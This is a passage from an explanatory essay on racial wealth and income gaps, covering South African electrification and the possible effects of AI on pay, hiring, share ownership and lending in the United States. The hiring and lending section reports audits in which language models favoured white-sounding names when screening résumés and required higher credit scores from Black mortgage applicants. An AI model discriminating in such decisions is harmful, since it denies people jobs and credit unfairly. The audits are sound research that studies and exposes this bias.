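Dinkelman also adjusted for distance to roads and towns, poverty, education and local labour markets. She estimated that electricity raised the share of women in work by 9 to 9.5 percentage points within five years. In a typical community with 264 women, that would mean 41 working instead of 18. The estimate for men was 3.5 points, too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

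Women probably gained time because electricity replaced some of the wood they had used for cooking. The supply could run only a few small appliances, so it probably did not attract factories. It may have helped people start small businesses at home, but Dinkelman had no direct evidence of this.

The result for women is uncertain because it depends on a small difference. Ten degrees of extra slope reduced the chance of a connection by only about 8 percentage points, so if electricity raised women's employment by 9 points, employment grew only about 0.7 points less in places ten degrees steeper. If half of that 0.7 came from the slope itself, for example because steep places are harder to travel from, the true effect of electricity would be 4.5 points.

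Dinkelman tested for this in 373 communities that already had electricity before 1996 and found no link between slope and women's employment growth. But Bensch, Gotz and Peters, in *Effects of rural electrification on employment*, repeated the study and found that slope did predict employment in areas without electricity, where it could not have affected employment through electrification. This is a serious objection to the design. Migration is another problem, because the population grew faster in the connected communities and some of the newcomers were better educated.

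Women's earnings also did not clearly rise with their employment. Using separate household surveys, Dinkelman found that where electricity spread, women's wages fell and their total earnings did not change significantly. Men's earnings rose by about 16 per cent in districts with an average increase in electrification. *Rural electrification, gender and the labor market* (2018), which used different methods, found higher annual incomes for both men and women in paid work.

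### Who owned the wealth after 1993

The figures in the table are estimates by Czajka and Gethin, except for the last row, which is the wealth ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two populations. Income is measured before taxes and government benefits.

| South Africa | 1993 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| White share of the population | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| Black share of the population | 75.9% | 82.2% |
| White-to-Black ratio of average income | 15.7 | 9.3 |
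| White-to-Black ratio of average wealth | 35 | 12 |
| Total white wealth divided by total Black wealth | 6.0 | 1.1 |

Average wealth therefore became much less unequal by race. The American ratio took about 150 years to fall from 23 to 6. Ordinary saving would have caused some of the South African fall, since the wealth ratio in 1993 was more than twice the income ratio.

The size of the fall is less certain than the table suggests. No South African record lists everyone's wealth, so economists estimate much of it from income. Chatterjee, Czajka and Gethin (2021), in *Wealth Inequality in South Africa, 1993-2017*, divide most pension wealth among people according to their current contributions, so a Black employee who has just started a well-paid job can appear to have more pension savings than they do. An estimate based more directly on household surveys puts average Black wealth at 6 per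 cent of average white wealth in 2019, a white-to-Black ratio of about 17.

Chatterjee and colleagues find that the richest tenth of South African adults owned 86 per cent of the country's wealth in 2017, and that this share had not fallen since 1993. The poorest half owed more than they owned. These figures do not separate people by race, so the racial wealth ratio could still have fallen if more Black people joined the richest tenth while most Black families gained little.

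Income data support this explanation. In the early 1970s more than 95 per cent of the top tenth of earners were white, but by the late 2010s 44 per cent were Black. Czajka and Gethin attribute almost half of the fall in the racial income ratio to especially fast income growth among the richest tenth of Black South Africans. They leave open whether this group gained more from the end of discriminatory laws or from later policies that favoured Black workers and businesses. The white-to-Coloured income ratio also fell, to 5.5 in 2019, while the white-to-Asian ratio stayed at about 2.5.

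### Why electricity did little for ownership

The timing makes electricity an unlikely cause of the narrowing. The racial income ratio fell by about 30 per cent between 1987 and 1993, before the main electrification programme began. It then rose from 15.7 to 17 by the mid-2000s, while millions of homes were getting electricity, and fell again later. Electricity could still have helped narrow the gap, but other changes had larger effects on the ratio.

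Even a generous estimate of the effect on incomes implies little new wealth. Suppose electricity raises a family's income by a quarter and the family saves 5 per cent of the increase. After twenty years, without interest, it has saved the equivalent of three months of its original income. South Africans' total wealth, by comparison, is more than two and a half times the country's annual income. Many families in Dinkelman's study were too poor to save, since 61 per cent of households had less than 6,000 rand a year, or about $840.

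When a power line raised the value of an American farm, the landowner could sell or mortgage it. A family in a former homeland usually had no title to its land, so it could not easily turn a better home into money. Unlike members of American rural cooperatives, it also did not own part of the power company. The richest tenth of South Africans owned 99.8 per cent of the country's shares and bonds, so profits from businesses that used electricity added very little to most families' wealth.

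Taxes and public spending moved far more money than land reform did. Czajka and Gethin estimate that taxes and spending transfer 12 to 13 per cent of national income to Black South Africans each year, and lower the 2019 income ratio from about 9.5 to 5.5. But most of this goes to schools, health care, cash grants and other services, which help families without giving them land or shares.

Sharing existing wealth would also reduce the racial wealth ratio less in South Africa, where most people are Black, than in the United States. In the United States, where about 12 per cent of people are Black, dividing a tenth of white wealth equally among Black Americans would reduce a ratio of 6 almost to 1. In South Africa, the same policy would reduce a ratio of 12 only to about 9.8, because wealth taken from a small white population would be divided among a much larger Black one.

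## What ownership, credit and jobs imply for gains from AI

Tractors, mechanical cotton pickers and combines replaced field workers, who were mostly poor and often Black. AI has so far been most useful for writing, programming, analysis and other desk work, much of it well paid. White and Asian Americans are more likely than Black and Hispanic Americans to have these jobs. AI could therefore narrow the racial pay gap by lowering pay near the top, but widen the wealth gap if the companies that build and use it keep the savings as profit.

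### Which workers AI reaches

AI exposure is an estimate of how much of a job's work AI could do or assist. In *On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers*, written for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Kneebone and Holmes (2025) used a government list of 41 work activities, such as processing information and scheduling, to estimate it. They ranked occupations by the importance of the activities that AI could most easily do or assist, and counted the top quarter as highly exposed. About 30.6 million people, 17 per cent of all workers, worked in these occupations in 2023.

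A fifth of those people lived in households with incomes below 80 per cent of the local median. They were more likely than other workers in such households to be white or Asian, and to be women. Half of them did office and administrative work. Their median earnings were $28,000 a year, compared with $23,000 for all workers in lower-income households, so AI could threaten some of the better-paid jobs that poorer families have.

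Across the whole workforce, Pew Research Center estimated that 13 per cent of Hispanic workers were in the jobs most exposed to AI in 2022 and 34 per cent were in the least exposed. Black workers were also more likely to be in the least exposed jobs than in the most exposed, by about 10 percentage points. Asian workers were more likely to be in the most exposed jobs than in the least exposed.

Pew's researchers used their own judgement to decide which activities AI could affect. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025) instead combined records of what people asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, with survey data on who does each job. It again found that white and especially Asian workers held jobs more exposed to AI. The two studies differed most on driving and operating machinery, where Pew had expected AI to matter a great deal but none of the requests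 to Claude matched the work.

The records show what people used Claude for but don't include users' race. A fifth of the requests matched the work of college teachers, and many of those probably came from students. Pew found in a 2025 survey that about seven in ten Black and Hispanic teenagers used chatbots, compared with 58 per cent of white teenagers, the reverse of the gap in home computers in the 1990s.

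McKinsey's *The impact of generative AI on Black communities* (2023) seems to contradict all this. It puts 24 per cent of Black workers and 20 per cent of white workers in occupations with more than 75 per cent "automation potential". But the occupations it lists as most at risk include factory production and food service, so the estimate covers machines that do physical work as well as chatbots.

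### Help or replacement

A job's exposure to AI doesn't show whether the worker will gain or lose. Software can now flag possible problems in medical scans, which is part of a radiologist's job. American hospitals still offered a record 1,451 training places in radiology in 2025, because doctors make the final diagnosis and talk to patients. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Someone whose job consists mostly of answering simple questions could be dismissed at the same level of exposure.

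Suppose 12 per cent of workers are Black and the rest are white, and that half of the white workers and 30 per cent of the Black workers have desk jobs. Desk jobs pay $80,000 a year and other jobs pay $40,000. The last row of the table assumes that shareholders receive everything employers save on pay, and that the average white family owns 12 times as much in shares as the average Black family, as in the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey.

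| Average yearly income | White | Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $60,000 | $52,000 | $8,000 |
| AI raises desk pay by 10% | $64,000 | $54,400 | $9,600 |
| AI lowers desk pay by 10% | $56,000 | $49,600 | $6,400 |
| The same, with the savings paid to shareholders | $60,280 | $49,960 | $10,320 |

The racial pay gap grows if AI helps desk workers, as it did when computers raised pay for analytic work. If AI replaces desk workers instead, the pay gap shrinks, although nobody's pay rises. But the savings go to shareholders, and through them white families on average recover all the pay they lost while Black families recover very little, so the total income gap is wider than before.

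### Pay and employment so far

Studies of actual pay disagree even about the direction of the change. *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) compares industries across states by their mix of occupations before the pandemic. Industries with one standard deviation more exposure to AI produced about 7 per cent more. Employment rose by 4 per cent where AI needed people to work with it and did not change significantly where AI could do the work without them. Makridis and Johnston report in an article about the research that hourly wages rose by about 1 per cent.

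Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found the opposite for pay. They compared jobs near the top and bottom of the exposure ranking, and estimated that wages fell by 4.9 per cent in the more exposed jobs and starting wages by about 11 per cent. They detected no change in employment.

Part of the disagreement comes from what the studies compared. Johnston and Makridis measured whole industries, including new firms and workers whose own tasks AI can't do. A growing software company, for example, may hire more salespeople while paying its new programmers less. Johnston and Makridis also estimate gains starting in 2021, when few people used AI at work. They credit early business tools such as GitHub Copilot, which suggests code. But desk-based industries also adapted more easily to the pandemic, which could explain some of the growth.

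Makridis and Johnston estimate that a one standard deviation increase in exposure to AI raises wages by 1.4 per cent for Black workers and 0.5 per cent for the comparison group, which would mean that AI was narrowing the pay gap. However, their estimate for all workers is 1.0 to 1.1 per cent. The average of 1.4 and 0.5 can be that high only if more than half of the workers are Black, so the racial figures probably contain an error or come from a different sample.

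More recent national figures are worse for Black workers, though nobody has shown that AI is the reason. Chakrabarti, Emanuel and colleagues, in *Economic Heterogeneity Indicators*, report that Black workers' earnings fell relative to white workers' between December 2025 and April 2026, and that their unemployment was still high compared with recent years. The Federal Reserve found that median family income rose by 7 per cent between its 2022 and 2025 surveys but fell for Black and Asian families. Asian workers' jobs are the most exposed to AI and Black workers' jobs are less exposed, so exposure alone does not explain why both groups lost income.

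### Fewer first jobs

The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for several million workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations more exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent, while the number in less exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

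Employment fell mostly because employers hired fewer people, not because they dismissed more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew in those where people use it as an assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the losses. The difference between occupations shrinks when they adjust for education, and some of the trends began before the public had chatbots.

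Their main findings compare age groups, not races. But a fall in hiring hurts a group that is entering an occupation more than one already established in it. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, 60 of them Black. Each year a tenth of the workers leave, whatever their race, and employers hire 100 new people, 12 of them Black. After five years the occupation has about 85 Black workers. If employers instead hire only 50 people a year, 6 of them Black, the number of Black workers stays at 60, even though nobody has lost a job because of race. Something similar happened when Black men moved into routine office jobs that computers were about to replace.

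McKinsey describes a related risk for people without degrees, who make up 74 per cent of Black workers. Within five years, one in eight of these workers had moved into a job, such as customer support, that pays more than $42,000 and can lead to a better one. McKinsey estimates that AI may be able to do about half of such jobs at some point between 2030 and 2060.

Savings affect how well a worker copes with losing a job. In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million workers most exposed to AI are in occupations whose workers are generally well placed to find other work. Another 6.1 million, mostly clerical and administrative workers, are badly placed because of limited savings, age, narrow skills or few local jobs. Women make up 86 per cent of this group. Their summary does not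 divide these workers by race, but a Black worker is likely to have less to live on than a white worker while looking for work. Chakrabarti and colleagues found that Black households' liquid assets, such as cash and bank deposits, were still lower after inflation at the end of 2025 than in 2019.

### Profits and the people who receive them

In their article, Makridis and Johnston calculate how much of the extra output went to workers. They use an estimate of 10 per cent for the rise in output, higher than the 7 per cent in the paper's abstract, and 4.8 per cent for the rise in total pay. Workers receive about 60 per cent of output to begin with, so their part of the gain is

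$$\frac{0.60 \times 4.8}{10} = 0.29$$

or 29 cents of each extra dollar. With the 7 per cent estimate and the same rise in pay, it would be 41 cents. Both are well below the 60 cents that would keep the labour share constant.

Suppose an industry produces 100, of which 60 goes to workers and 40 to owners. Output then rises to 110, with 62.9 going to workers and 47.1 to owners. Workers' pay has risen by 5 per cent and owners' income by 18 per cent. The labour share has fallen from 60 to 57 per cent, or about three percentage points. Makridis and Johnston report a fall of five percentage points, but they may have meant a fall of 5 per cent.

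Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that automation can raise output so much that wages rise even as the labour share, the part of output that goes to workers, falls. They estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American wages between 1954 and 2019. If they are right, AI could raise both Black and white wages and still widen the wealth gap, because the income of capital owners would rise faster than wages.

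Shares have gained value during the AI boom. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) reports that the richest 1 per cent of households held 31.7 per cent of American wealth in the third quarter of 2025, mainly because share prices had risen for three years. Chakrabarti and colleagues find that wealth per household grew at similar rates across racial groups from 2019, but grew especially strongly among white households since 2023. The timing fits a boom led by AI companies, although these figures do not separate AI shares from others.

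A worker with an ordinary retirement fund probably owns a little of Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. Private AI companies are harder to invest in. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, OpenAI's non-profit foundation about 26 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. Federal rules limit most direct investment in private companies to people who earn more than $200,000 a year or have over $1 million in wealth, excluding their home. The average Black family's wealth, including the home, is about a quarter of that $1 million threshold.

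### A 20 per cent rise in share prices

The invented households from the first section show how hard it is for wages to offset a share boom. White wealth is 600 and Black wealth is 100. Suppose shares make up 30 per cent of white wealth and 10 per cent of Black wealth, and AI raises all share prices by 20 per cent. White households gain 36 and Black households gain 2, so the wealth ratio rises from 6 to 6.24. To bring it back to 6, Black households would have to save another 4. At a saving rate of 5 per cent, that would take 80 of extra income, which is more than their yearly income of 50.

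The Federal Reserve's *Greater Wealth, Greater Uncertainty* (2023) puts average wealth in 2022 at about $1,367,000 for white families and $211,000 for Black families. Pew Research Center's figures on share ownership imply that shares made up about 27 per cent of white families' wealth and 15 per cent of Black families' wealth.

| Effect of a 20% rise in share prices | Invented households | 2022 survey |
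|---|---|---|
| Shares as part of white and Black wealth | 30% and 10% | 27% and 15% |
| White gain | 36 | $75,000 |
| Black gain | 2 | $6,300 |
| Wealth ratio before and after | 6.00 and 6.24 | 6.47 and 6.62 |
| Extra Black saving needed to restore the ratio | 4 | $5,300 |
| Extra Black income needed, at a 5% saving rate | 80 | $106,000 |

The real portfolios are less unequal than the invented ones, so the ratio rises less. Even so, if the average Black family saved 5 per cent of any extra pay, it would need an extra $10,600 a year for ten years to make up for a share boom that could happen within months.

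The national survey could easily be too imprecise to detect a change of this size. Its estimate of average Black wealth in 2022 has a standard error of about $27,000. Moving that estimate alone by one standard error in either direction gives a white-to-Black wealth ratio between 5.7 and 7.4. The reported rise from about 6.5 in 2022 to 7 in 2025 may therefore be partly due to chance.

Share prices can also fall. If investors decided they had expected too much of AI and prices dropped by 20 per cent, the ratio in the invented example would fall from 6 to 5.76, and both groups would be poorer.

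### McKinsey's $43 billion

McKinsey projects that by 2045 generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, could widen the gap between Black and white households by $43 billion a year. The projection has four steps:

- AI creates about $7 trillion of value a year worldwide, almost $2 trillion of it in the United States.
- About 30 per cent of the American part becomes household wealth, which McKinsey puts at nearly $500 billion.
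- Divided among 143.4 million households, that is $3,400 each.
- Black Americans receive "only about 38 cents of every dollar of new household wealth".

In the last step, McKinsey probably means that the average Black household receives 38 cents for each dollar that another household receives. Taken literally, the step would give 38 per cent of the new wealth to 13 per cent of the population, which would shrink the racial gap. If 13 per cent of households are Black, the 38-cent ratio gives each of them about $1,400 and every other household about $3,700. Multiplying the difference by 18.6 million Black households gives $43 billion.

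That sum widens the gap in dollars but lowers the white-to-Black wealth ratio, because the new wealth is split 2.6 to 1 and existing wealth is split 7 to 1. Adding ten years of the new wealth to average family wealth in 2025 would lower the ratio from 7.0 to about 6.8 and widen the gap by $23,000 per family.

The 38 cents is also too high if most of the new wealth comes from rising share prices. In 2022 the average Black family owned about 8 cents in shares for every dollar in shares the average white family owned. If we use 8 cents instead of 38, the wealth gap grows by $66 billion a year rather than $43 billion, and the wealth ratio also rises.

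The $500 billion a year is the least well-supported number in McKinsey's estimate. McKinsey doesn't explain why 30 per cent of the value AI creates should become wealth, and a simple 30 per cent of $2 trillion is $600 billion, not $500 billion. American household wealth rose by twelve times that yearly figure of $500 billion in a single quarter of 2025. The $43 billion is therefore better read as an illustration of unequal ownership than as a forecast.

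### AI in hiring and lending

Employers and lenders also use AI to decide whom to hire and lend to. Humber, Pappoe and Pantoja-Benavides (2026), in *AI in the Racial Wealth Gap*, interviewed people of color who believed that AI had affected their search for jobs, loans or housing. The report, written for the Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, describes applicants whom lenders refused despite good credit scores, and one who found a home only after talking to Black property managers willing to look beyond the score. Most interviewees had not known that AI was involved.

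*AI in the Racial Wealth Gap* reports interviews with people who believe AI harmed them. Some who were refused housing ran up credit card debt, which lowered their credit scores and made another refusal more likely. The interviews cannot show how often this happens, or whether a human would have decided differently.

Humber and colleagues also say that Black mortgage applicants are 80 per cent more likely to be refused. The news organisation The Markup reached the same figure in 2021 by comparing applicants with similar incomes and loans. It did not have their credit scores, and the figure covers decisions by people as well as by software.

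Audits provide better evidence because researchers can change an applicant's race and leave everything else the same. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan put different names on more than 500 résumés and used three AI models to measure how well each résumé matched a job description. The models favoured names typical of white Americans in 85 per cent of the tests and names typical of Black Americans in 9 per cent.

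Other audits found smaller differences or the opposite bias. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had chatbots score about 361,000 invented résumés. Black men scored lower than similar white men, enough to reduce their chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points, while women of both races scored higher. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that several leading models favoured Black applicants over white ones when the prompt included realistic details about the employer. The bias is hard to predict because it can change direction with the wording of the prompt. Companies also replace their models often, so an audit of last year's model may be a poor guide to this year's.

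In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, Donald Bowen and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots real mortgage applications with the race and credit score changed. Black applicants needed credit scores about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval. The difference almost disappeared when the researchers told the chatbots to make unbiased decisions. Lenders normally use specialised scoring software that never receives the applicant's race, so the experiment shows what could go wrong if they switched to chatbots.

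Shared hiring software creates another danger. If ten employers judge an applicant independently and each has a 20 per cent chance of offering an interview, the applicant has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one. If all ten use the same program that gives them all the same answer, the chance falls to 20 per cent. A small bias in one widely used program could therefore do more harm than the same bias in a single recruiter.

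### Remedies

Training affects wealth slowly because it works through wages. If it raised every Black income in the invented example by a tenth, from 50 to 55, Black households would save an extra 0.25 a year and take 16 years to make up for a single 20 per cent rise in share prices. It is also unclear what to teach. Workforce agencies told Kneebone and Holmes that AI courses might be out of date before students could use them, and trainers had seen few employers ask for specific AI skills. Some suggested support like the federal programme for workers who lost jobs to imports. Income support would at least protect savings while people looked for work.

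Child investment accounts give families shares directly. The 2025 tax law puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, invested in American companies, and lets families add up to $5,000 a year. At 5 per cent a year above inflation, the $1,000 grows to about $2,400 in 18 years. A family that also adds $5,000 every year ends up with about $143,000. Equal grants lower the wealth ratio slightly, but family contributions could outweigh that effect, because white families have more to spare. Connecticut instead invests $3,200 for each baby whose birth its Medicaid programme covers, which directs the money to poorer families. Darity and Hamilton's "baby bonds" would give the largest sums to children whose families have the least wealth.

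A public fund could own shares in AI companies on everyone's behalf. Alaska already pays each resident an equal yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021) that large companies give a national fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their value every year.

Equal payments to all households can offset most of the rise in the ratio. Suppose a fund buys a tenth of all shares at market price before the 20 per cent rise in the invented example, then divides its gain equally among all households, 12 per cent of them Black. Each household receives about 3.2. White wealth ends at 635.6 and Black wealth at 105, so the ratio is 6.05 instead of 6.24. A fund with 13 per cent of the shares would keep it at 6. This calculation ignores interest on any money the government borrowed to buy the shares, and taxpayers would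 share the loss if prices fell.

Lending and hiring rules affect access to credit and jobs, and governments have recently weakened some of them. A 2024 Colorado law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI and to assess its effects. According to Humber and colleagues, the state replaced it in 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law will give people rights to notice, an explanation, corrections and human review after certain important decisions. An explanation can help someone whose file contains a mistake, but it won't show whether the same software approved a white applicant with the same file.

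Regulators could check whether lending software treats borrowers differently by race by requiring audits like those of Bowen and colleagues. Testing software thousands of times with only the race changed is much cheaper than sending pairs of people to banks. These audits would not catch software that charges more to borrowers who compare fewer offers, so regulators would also need data on actual prices and approvals by race. But in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases against policies that treat everyone alike but harm one racial group more.

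Parker and Williams want Congress to respond to the fall in Black wealth by expanding tax credits and protecting homebuyers. Both would help families whose wealth is mainly in a house, and a tax credit would also help people who lose pay to AI. But neither would give those families shares that rise in price when AI succeeds.
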